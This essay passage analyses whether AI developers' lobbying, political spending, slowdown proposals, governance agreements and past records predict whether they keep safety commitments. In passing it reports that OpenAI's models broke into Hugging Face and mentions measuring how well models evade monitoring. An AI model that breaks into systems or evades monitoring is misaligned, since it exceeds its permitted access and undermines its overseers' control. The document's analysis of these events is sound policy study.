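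There is a similar gap between companies' climate pledges and their lobbying. For its 2023 report *Net Zero Greenwash*, InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, examined nearly 300 of the world's largest companies with net-zero or similar targets. It judged 58% of them to be at risk of greenwashing because their lobbying did not support the policies that such targets depend on. InfluenceMap's scores depend heavily on judgment, but they suggest that a company's pledge is a poor guide to what its lobbyists ask for.

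### Positions on the state bills

The Future of Life Institute has recorded the American developers' positions on California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026.

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | None listed | Endorsed |
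| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | None listed | Endorsed |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through a trade group |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Opposed through affiliated groups | Opposed through a trade group |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

OpenAI seems to have moved from opposing safety bills to endorsing them, but the bills have also changed. OpenAI's objections to SB 1047 included the bill's requirement for third-party evaluations, and CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the ones that mirrored what the industry already did. A company can start supporting regulation without changing its position if legislators move closer to that position.

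A company that takes no public stance on a bill can still oppose it through a trade group. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, records that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Meta and Google, opposed the bill unless it was amended. A member may disagree with its trade group, so this is weaker evidence than a letter from the company itself, but a company that disagreed strongly could have said so.

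The 2026 index found a gap between leaders' reassuring messages and their companies' conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. That gap extends to their positions on legislation. For example, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared the risks of AI to climate change and warned against the same delay in responding, while trade groups representing Google fought the state bills. Hassabis may be sincere, since he does not run Google's lobbying. But if he can't decide Google's position on a bill, he may not be able to stop a Google release either.

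The developers have since taken their arguments to Washington. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause. The law would adopt the requirements shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override the state laws. It would also require a government evaluation before each release, but the evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Khan's main worry is that Congress could override the state laws at once, while the tests, definitions and auditors meant to replace them would take years to develop.

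Eight days later Anthropic proposed a stricter system, in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed its tests. Within days, the Commerce Department used roughly this kind of power when it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable and Mythos. Anthropic obeyed but disputed the decision. Disputing it wasn't hypocritical, because a company can want a regulator and still think the regulator has made a mistake. But any company would probably have obeyed such an order, so the episode is weak evidence that Anthropic's advocacy was sincere.

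In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared privately with a few congressional offices leaked to the press, which let outsiders compare it with the company's public proposal. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the company's public ideas into legislative language but did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company's own draft is its opening request, so it was a bad sign that the draft already contained compromises. Mowshowitz later judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Anthropic had opposed attempts to override state laws in 2025.

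Cimino's defence is reasonable for the newest ideas, because they are hard to turn into law. It is less convincing for state laws, which the company could have left alone.

### Political money

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded the political group Leading the Future with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to the Future of Life Institute, the group has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 and had spent almost $16 million by May 2026 on candidates of both parties who want a single national framework. The institute says the group aims to fight "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release and liability requirements. In November 2025, the group chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Meta has set up political groups of its own. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to Public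 First Action, which supports AI guardrails and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties.

Anthropic's $20 million donation was not much of a sacrifice, since the company was earning more than that in revenue every three hours by the end of July 2026. The donation's purpose is more informative than its size, because the company spent the money to elect people who would regulate it, though they would regulate its rivals too.

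OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, says the company does not directly fund any super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. But OpenAI's June blueprint calls for mandatory evaluation before release and liability for severe harms, and Leading the Future, a political group funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes both kinds of rules. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Encode's Nathan Calvin called an earlier OpenAI policy paper a real improvement but pointed to the same group. Brockman's donations are personal, but he helps run the company, and in November he signed its proposal for industry-wide limits on AI. If Leading the Future campaigns against a bill with such limits and Brockman keeps funding the group, outsiders should give more weight to his donations than to the proposal.

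### Why a company might want a rule that costs it money

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as Salop and Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a company sells something for $10 that costs it $7 to provide, and a new rule adds $1 to its costs and $3 to those of its rivals. If the rivals raise their prices by $3, the company can charge $12, make $4 on each sale instead of $3, and still undercut them. It gains whenever the rule raises the market price by more than the company's own cost per sale, as long as it doesn't lose too many customers. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) uses this logic to explain why some firms support climate regulation that they expect to cost their competitors more than themselves.

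Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this account fairly well. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. A developer that already publishes safety reports spends little more when the law requires them, while a rival that has never written one has to hire people to do it. However, SB 53 exempts small companies from most of its duties. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million, so the law would do little to hold back start-ups.

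Supporting a rule for selfish reasons makes a company look worse, but it only slightly weakens the prediction that the company will comply. If a company supports a rule because compliance requires little sacrifice, it will probably comply. But its support is almost no help in predicting whether it would keep a promise that requires a large sacrifice.

DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), shows how support for a rule can follow profit. These gases, used in refrigerators and spray cans, damaged the ozone layer. In 1975 DuPont ran newspaper advertisements promising to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It then spent most of a decade arguing that the evidence was insufficient, and in 1980 it helped found an industry alliance against regulation. In 1986 it supported international limits, and governments agreed the Montreal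 Protocol a year later. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air*, argued in 1997 that DuPont expected the limits to create a market for substitutes, which it could sell at higher margins than CFCs.

In early 1988, three senators reminded DuPont of its promise, and the company's chairman replied that the evidence did not yet justify drastic cuts. Eleven days after his letter, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected. By the end of March, DuPont had announced that it would phase out CFCs.

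DuPont kept its promise 13 years after making it. By then both the science and the company's commercial interests had changed, and it is unclear from this case which mattered more. DuPont had written its if-then commitment so that it could judge for itself whether the condition had been met, as AI developers mostly do with theirs. It wanted an international rule partly because a purely American one would have shifted business to foreign producers, and AI developers now make the same argument about slowing down.

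### Anthropic under a law it had endorsed

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, and the law took effect less than four months later. This case comes closest to testing whether a developer will obey a rule it asked for.

By September the bill required much less than it had at first. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators had responded to opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty. Developers would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and would send the state confidential summaries instead. The committee did not attribute any of these changes to Anthropic, but Anthropic's endorsement would have been stronger evidence if the bill had still included the audits. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy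 group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the final law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with the law. Anthropic wrote a new document for this purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the older policy, because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises remained in the older policy, which the law did not oblige Anthropic to follow.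 Two months later, the company removed its commitment to pause from that policy. Gallagher adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

Anthropic says the framework grew out of practices it has followed for years and will be used to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary so that it can describe what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. A decent argument for this is that making every written promise legally binding would reward developers for wording their promises loosely.

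If Anthropic had used its old policy as its SB 53 framework, it could probably still have dropped the pause commitment. The law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes and justifies the change, as Anthropic did with version 3.0 of its policy. The voluntary policy is also partly subject to the law, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

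Anthropic's own argument for SB 53 counts most against the company. When it published its compliance framework, it praised the law for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensifies. But it had left its most important commitment out of that framework, the document the law protects, and it soon abandoned that commitment openly.

The endorsement therefore correctly indicated that Anthropic would publish what the law required on time, but not whether the company would use the law to restrict itself. Anthropic chose not to write the pause into its compliance framework, where breaking it would have been illegal until the company openly changed it.

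### Offers to slow down if everyone else does

In 2026 developers began to call for a way to slow AI development, which would burden them much more than publishing documents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that employees and senior executives of these companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down. Dario Amodei signed the statement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories want the ability to slow down but are not asking anyone to do so now. By September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,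 had warned that no developer could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the others do. If AI developers are in one, an honest company would offer to slow down on the condition that the others did too. A company that planned to cheat or expected no agreement would make the same offer, so the offer does not show that a company is honest. ExxonMobil had publicly supported a carbon tax for years when, in 2021, undercover Greenpeace reporters recorded one of its lobbyists saying that the tax was not going to happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive apologised and said the remarks did not represent the company's position. Whether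 or not they did, supporting a rule that is never adopted does not require a company to change anything it does.

OpenAI published Altman and Brockman's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a series of agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Pachocki had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that each company would test its models on its own private code, and that the essay names no outside verifier. Under the proposal, OpenAI would give something up only once its rivals had agreed to a limit and OpenAI had reached it. The essay also mentions OpenAI's pause in September, "at a real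 competitive cost". The pause is better evidence than the proposal because OpenAI has already made that sacrifice.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out his objections. Perplexity is measured after the first stage of training, so it misses what models learn later through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was more advanced than its o3 by this measure but scored lower on Anthropic's internal index of ability (137 points to 149), so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make the perplexity score look worse without weakening the model, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He admitted that flaws in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning had contributed to some recent incidents.

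OpenAI's paper to the European Commission asked for lighter duties, while Kaplan wanted to measure more things, including how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. That difference is a reason to be less suspicious of Anthropic, even though it wanted limits in general and objected to the first concrete one. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own figures and suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Publishing the figures carried little risk for Anthropic, but embedded evaluators could do it serious harm because they might contradict the company about its own models. Letting them in would therefore be much stronger evidence than recommending them.

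Amodei's proposal is the only one of the three that its author has begun to follow without waiting for rivals. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that he wants a mandatory waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a 14-day wait, which is much shorter but already delays its own research.

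Sceptics think that OpenAI and Anthropic simply want to stop competing. InfoQ quotes one who accuses OpenAI of begging for a freeze before its money runs out, and Anthropic of seeking a federal charter that would protect it from competitors. Le Recul's *Anthropic veut ralentir l'IA* (2026) adds that Amodei's first essay on slowing down, in September, asked for an exemption from competition law about a month before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Competitors who agree to limit what they make can break that law, so a sincere slowdown might well need an exemption, as would a cartel. The terms of the agreement should help distinguish the two. A cartel would want to set its own limits and keep new companies out, and would have little use for limits that a regulator set and then lifted once the safeguards worked.

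### When advocacy is good evidence

Opposing a bill is not always a bad sign, because a company that intends to obey a rule has more reason to fight over its wording than one that intends to ignore it. When Google's trade group complained that SB 53 might expose trade secrets, it was at least assuming that its members would hand over the information. Outsiders learn more from the changes a company requests than from whether it supports the bill. Asking to remove outside checks is harder to excuse than asking for a clearer definition, which is compatible with good faith.

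A company's support for a safety rule is good evidence that it will keep its promises when the rule would bind it soon, because executives find it easy to back a duty that will fall on their successors. The rule must also cost the company more than it would gain from rivals raising prices or losing customers, and the company must ask for the same thing in private. None of the AI cases so far meets all of these conditions. Anthropic supported SB 53 shortly before it took effect, but the law required little that the company wasn't already doing. Anthropic's proposal to let the government block releases could be very expensive for the company, but Congress has not adopted it. OpenAI lobbied the EU on a law with real costs, but privately asked for fewer duties.

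Developers could make their advocacy much more informative by publishing every draft and comment they send to legislators on the day they send it. The public saw OpenAI's European paper only through freedom of information requests, nine months after it was sent, and saw Anthropic's draft bill only because somebody leaked it. Same-day publication would be a useful signal because it would mainly embarrass companies whose private requests don't match their speeches.

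## How competition, ownership and law can outweigh a good record

A company can make a promise sincerely and still break it later because a rival has caught up, the owners want something else, or the people who cared about the promise have left. Some critics conclude that outsiders should ignore a developer's history and study the current pressures on it. Press made a similar argument about threats of war.

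### When rivals won't wait

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht applied this argument to AI developers in July 2024. They wrote that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", in a passage that Gallagher quotes. Training runs cost billions of dollars, and investors and companies that supply computing power pay for them. Hermle and Leicht think these backers will not tolerate a safety commitment that reduces returns. A developer that keeps such a commitment therefore risks losing the funding for its next model to a less careful rival, so even a sincere developer has to adapt or fall behind.

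Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which seems to support the prediction. But Anthropic then delayed a training run by at least six weeks, although no promise required it to. Hermle and Leicht could answer that a company earning billions of dollars a month can afford a six-week delay. That may be true, but they would then have to specify how much a company must stand to lose before it drops a promise. Without that threshold, their argument would fit any outcome, whether a company pauses or breaks its promise.

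People inside the companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, employees of several developers asked the US government to help build tools to slow down and acknowledged that no company could do so alone under "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported. The signatories included Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026), so senior staff shared the concern. They know their companies well, but an executive who wants to keep going also has a reason to blame the competition.

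In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, and that some feared executives would choose profits over safety. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

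Mills's sources are anonymous, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. They were also only predicting a decision. Still, both companies had recently delayed or cancelled something for safety reasons, and employees who knew this were not reassured.

Some people at both companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A developer could then keep every promise about releases while using its best model to speed up its own research. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A record of careful releases is therefore weak evidence of how a developer will use the models it keeps internal.

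### Why a pledge needs a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models mathematically a race between two AI developers for a large prize. Each can take precautions, which cost money, or skip them and work *s* times as fast. The first to finish wins the prize, and they share it if they finish together. A developer that skips precautions also runs a risk *p* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

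If the prize is much larger than anything the developers earn along the way, two thresholds decide the outcome:

both do better if both are careful when p > 1 − 1/s

carelessness spreads anyway when p < 1 − 1/(3s)

Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. The thresholds are then 33% and 78%. Between them, each developer gains by being careless, even though both would win more if both were careful. At a risk of 50%, for example, two careful developers each win an average of 0.5 prizes in the time a careful developer takes to finish one race, while two careless ones win 0.375 each. But a careless developer facing a careful one wins 0.75 and leaves its rival almost nothing. A careless developer therefore wins more whatever its rival does, and carelessness spreads because developers in the model copy whoever is doing well.

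Han and colleagues then let developers agree beforehand to be careful. If one breaks the agreement, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. A developer that never agreed goes unpunished. With these sanctions, voluntary commitments led to good outcomes in every version of the short race they studied. Without sanctions, by the numbers above, a developer that breaks its pledge still wins 0.75 against a rival that keeps its own, so it has the same reason to be careless as before.

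In the model, developers can see who broke the agreement, which makes punishment easier than it is in practice. The model also counts only the developers' winnings, so it treats carelessness as the better choice for everyone when the risk of disaster is below 33%. Counting only their winnings might be acceptable for a disaster that ruins one company's product, but not for one that harms the public.

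### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without the staff and Microsoft's computing power.

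In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, under the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return for the attorney general not objecting. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced a similar decision, with conditions that include advance notice of significant governance changes.

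The California agreement gives OpenAI's nonprofit the sole power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI also cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, whereas a developer can rewrite a safety framework whenever it likes.

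The agreement has weaknesses too. It sets no fixed penalty, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a new mission for the company, but the agreement grants no explicit veto. The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board may give up. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that has criticised the restructuring, points out that the nonprofit is not the only party with the right to fire the company's directors.

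### The first year of the agreement

Critics published the *OpenAI Report Card* for the agreement's first anniversary. The agreement's text supports some of their complaints more than others.

The agreement required that, within a year, a second director besides the committee's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The critics accept that the appointment met the requirement but call it the bare minimum. It served the clause's purpose, though a stricter reader could object that the agreement refers to a "current" director, which might mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

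Their worry about the other directors is more serious. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, including two finance executives who joined both boards in July. When the nonprofit has to approve something the company wants, mostly the same people represent both sides. The agreement allows this, and its main remedy is annual training on the directors' duties, which seems rather weak.

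The critics also wrote, incorrectly, that the agreement requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the safety committee properly. The company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement, but the agreement sets no minimum for the committee. The critics also accuse OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, but one of them, which OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power, closed 17 months before the agreement. Closing safety teams may be a bad sign even when it doesn't breach the agreement.

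OpenAI therefore kept a dated promise that was easy to check. The committee's power to stop a release matters much more, but outsiders have little evidence of how the committee would use it. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an employee, the company's head of safety systems, gave the explanation, so the cancellation does not show that the committee would overrule management.

Anthropic's ownership has also changed, now that the company has sold shares to the public. Its earlier sacrifices are still evidence about its leaders, but those leaders now answer to new investors who may have bought shares for the growth. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to protect the mission in this situation, but it has not yet faced a public test in which the mission and the share price clearly conflict.

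### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman and Greg Brockman in court of abandoning its founding mission and profiting from the change, which they denied. In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors rejected his claims in less than two hours. The verdict was unanimous but advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), and the judge agreed with it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

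The jury found that Musk had sued too late and never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Fortune (2026) reported that he had missed a three-year time limit and that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal. OpenAI's lawyer told the Daily Journal that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", but that claim goes further than the verdict.

The time limit is a problem for anyone relying on such promises, because a company can move away from its mission through a series of deals over many years, and it may be unclear which one broke the promise. The first deal may offer little evidence of a breach, but someone who waits for more may miss the deadline to sue. The judge had earlier refused to dismiss the case over timing, because on Musk's account he was still within the limit, so the question was left for trial.

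The attorneys general were in a much better position because they could examine OpenAI's plan before it took effect and ask for written terms. A founding promise is therefore more believable if somebody can enforce it in advance and is willing to do so.

### When the people behind a promise leave

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, and Jack Clark, then its policy director, were involved in the company's cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019. Both later left and helped found Anthropic. If their judgement explains the caution, the GPT-2 case is at least as much evidence about Anthropic today as about OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's disbanded safety team, also left for Anthropic in 2024.

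*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported more departures in February 2026, when researchers working on safety guardrails left both OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause about two weeks later, though the timing may be a coincidence. Later that year, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before its models broke into Hugging Face. Its Preparedness Framework remained in place after the team was dissolved, and OpenAI may have given the team's work to other staff.

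A written promise usually leaves some decisions to judgement, such as whether a test result is close enough to a threshold to worry about. The people who wrote the promise know what it was for and may be embarrassed to interpret it loosely, but if they leave, their replacements have only the wording to guide them. If the employees most worried about a decision resign, the next such decision will also meet less resistance, even if the company never changes its policy.

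People also leave for better pay or because they are tired, so a count of departures is a poor measure. It is more informative to know whether someone who left had the power to stop a release, and whether their successor has it. What people say when they leave can also help, if they are free to speak. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they criticised the company, under the terms of their exit agreements. OpenAI dropped those terms once they became public, but silence from people who left before then is little reassurance. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, which gives them an alternative to resigning.

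### What the laws can enforce

American law mostly holds a developer to its own framework, while European law imposes duties that apply whatever the company has promised.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a framework; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
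| AI Act (EU) | Assess and reduce systemic risks, with the code of practice as one way to show compliance | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026, for fines on general-purpose models |

Anthropic's revenue would cover California's maximum fine in about eight minutes at the rate it was earning in July 2026. After a full year at that rate, the maximum European fine would be about $2 billion. Only the European fine is large enough to change a decision by its size alone. A developer that abandons the EU's code of practice must prove in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

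Enforcement has barely begun. The *OpenAI Report Card* records that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face break-in. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. Neither the investigation nor the demand is a finding of wrongdoing.

The FTC could matter for voluntary promises because it can treat a company's misleading public statement as deception even if no law required the statement. In 2012 Facebook accepted a binding order to settle charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The order made breaking those promises far more expensive, but the threat of a larger penalty apparently didn't prevent a violation.

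The American laws also let the companies set their own standards. Gallagher contrasts this with accounting, where an independent body writes the rules that auditors apply and a federal regulator oversees that body. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher cites, argues that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. He is probably right about legislators, but an independent standards body could revise its rules much faster.

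### What happens when regulators are watching

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) is the study most relevant to these laws. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to examine when facilities that promised to police themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Follow-through was also more likely when facilities had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

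The second finding is consistent with the game model, in which promises need punishment to hold, if companies are free to make a promise and know that somebody will check whether they keep it. Developers in the model choose whether to make a pledge, and only those that break it face punishment. In contrast, a facility that promises to police itself because a regulator has just threatened it may only want to make the threat go away.

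Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can use a company's own wish to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Under SB 53, that enforcement exists mostly in the text of the law, since there are no regular inspections. Developers covered by the law therefore face a weaker version of the conditions under which companies best kept their promises.

### Same pressure, different conduct

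Companies in the same position often act differently, so present circumstances don't decide everything. When the Pentagon demanded broader terms in February 2026, Anthropic refused and OpenAI reached an agreement the same night. Every company that signed the Seoul pledge had the same deadline, but only most of them published a framework, and the others published nothing. The Future of Life Institute's grades for competing developers range from C+ to F.

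The companies' positions differed slightly, since Anthropic may have risked losing more staff than a rival would have by giving in to the Pentagon. A developer may behave well because its leaders care, because good behaviour attracts staff and customers, or because it earns enough to afford it. Only the first reason is likely to last once caution is no longer profitable. Past conduct does not easily show which reason applies unless the company has also behaved well when it was short of money or when doing so was unpopular.

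Short and Toffel provide better evidence that a bad record has predictive value, because they compared many facilities under the same federal law. Regulators and competitors also mattered, but facilities with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves. Because this finding is about facilities that had broken rules before, it supports distrust of a bad record more directly than confidence in a good one.

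### How much to discount an old record

A simple way to allow for change is to average two estimates. One comes from the company's record, and the other is the base rate for companies now in its position:

new estimate = q × estimate from the record + (1 − q) × base rate

Here *q* is the probability that the company still makes decisions much as it did when it built the record. Suppose companies keep an expensive kind of promise 20% of the time, and this company once made a sacrifice that reliable companies are three times as likely to make as unreliable ones. If *q* is 100%, the record raises the estimated chance that the company will keep such a promise from 20% to 43%. If it has since sold shares to the public and lost half its senior safety staff, an outsider might set *q* at 50%, which lowers the estimate to 31%. At a *q* of 20%, the estimate is 25%, only five percentage points higher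 than it would be without the record.

A bad record likewise becomes weaker evidence after a real change of leadership. If a company once broke an easy promise, the estimated chance that it will keep a safety promise might rise from 8% to 14% under new managers. They deserve some benefit of the doubt, but less trust than a company that has kept its promises.

Higher stakes need a different adjustment, because the same people may still be in charge. The best comparison is with the largest sacrifice the company has already made. Anthropic's six-week delay is decent evidence that it would accept another of about the same length. If a promise would require a year's delay, outsiders should rely mainly on how often developers have accepted long delays, and no leading developer has yet accepted one of a year.

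A new law with inspections and large fines can make even a company with a poor record more likely to comply, so its old failures deserve less weight. If legislators remove a law, the good conduct it required becomes weaker evidence of what a company will do next. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without any federal requirement for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher. If Congress did that, a safety report that a developer had published under SB 53 would be poor evidence that it would publish the next one. A report it had published before the law existed would be better evidence, provided the same people still ran the company.
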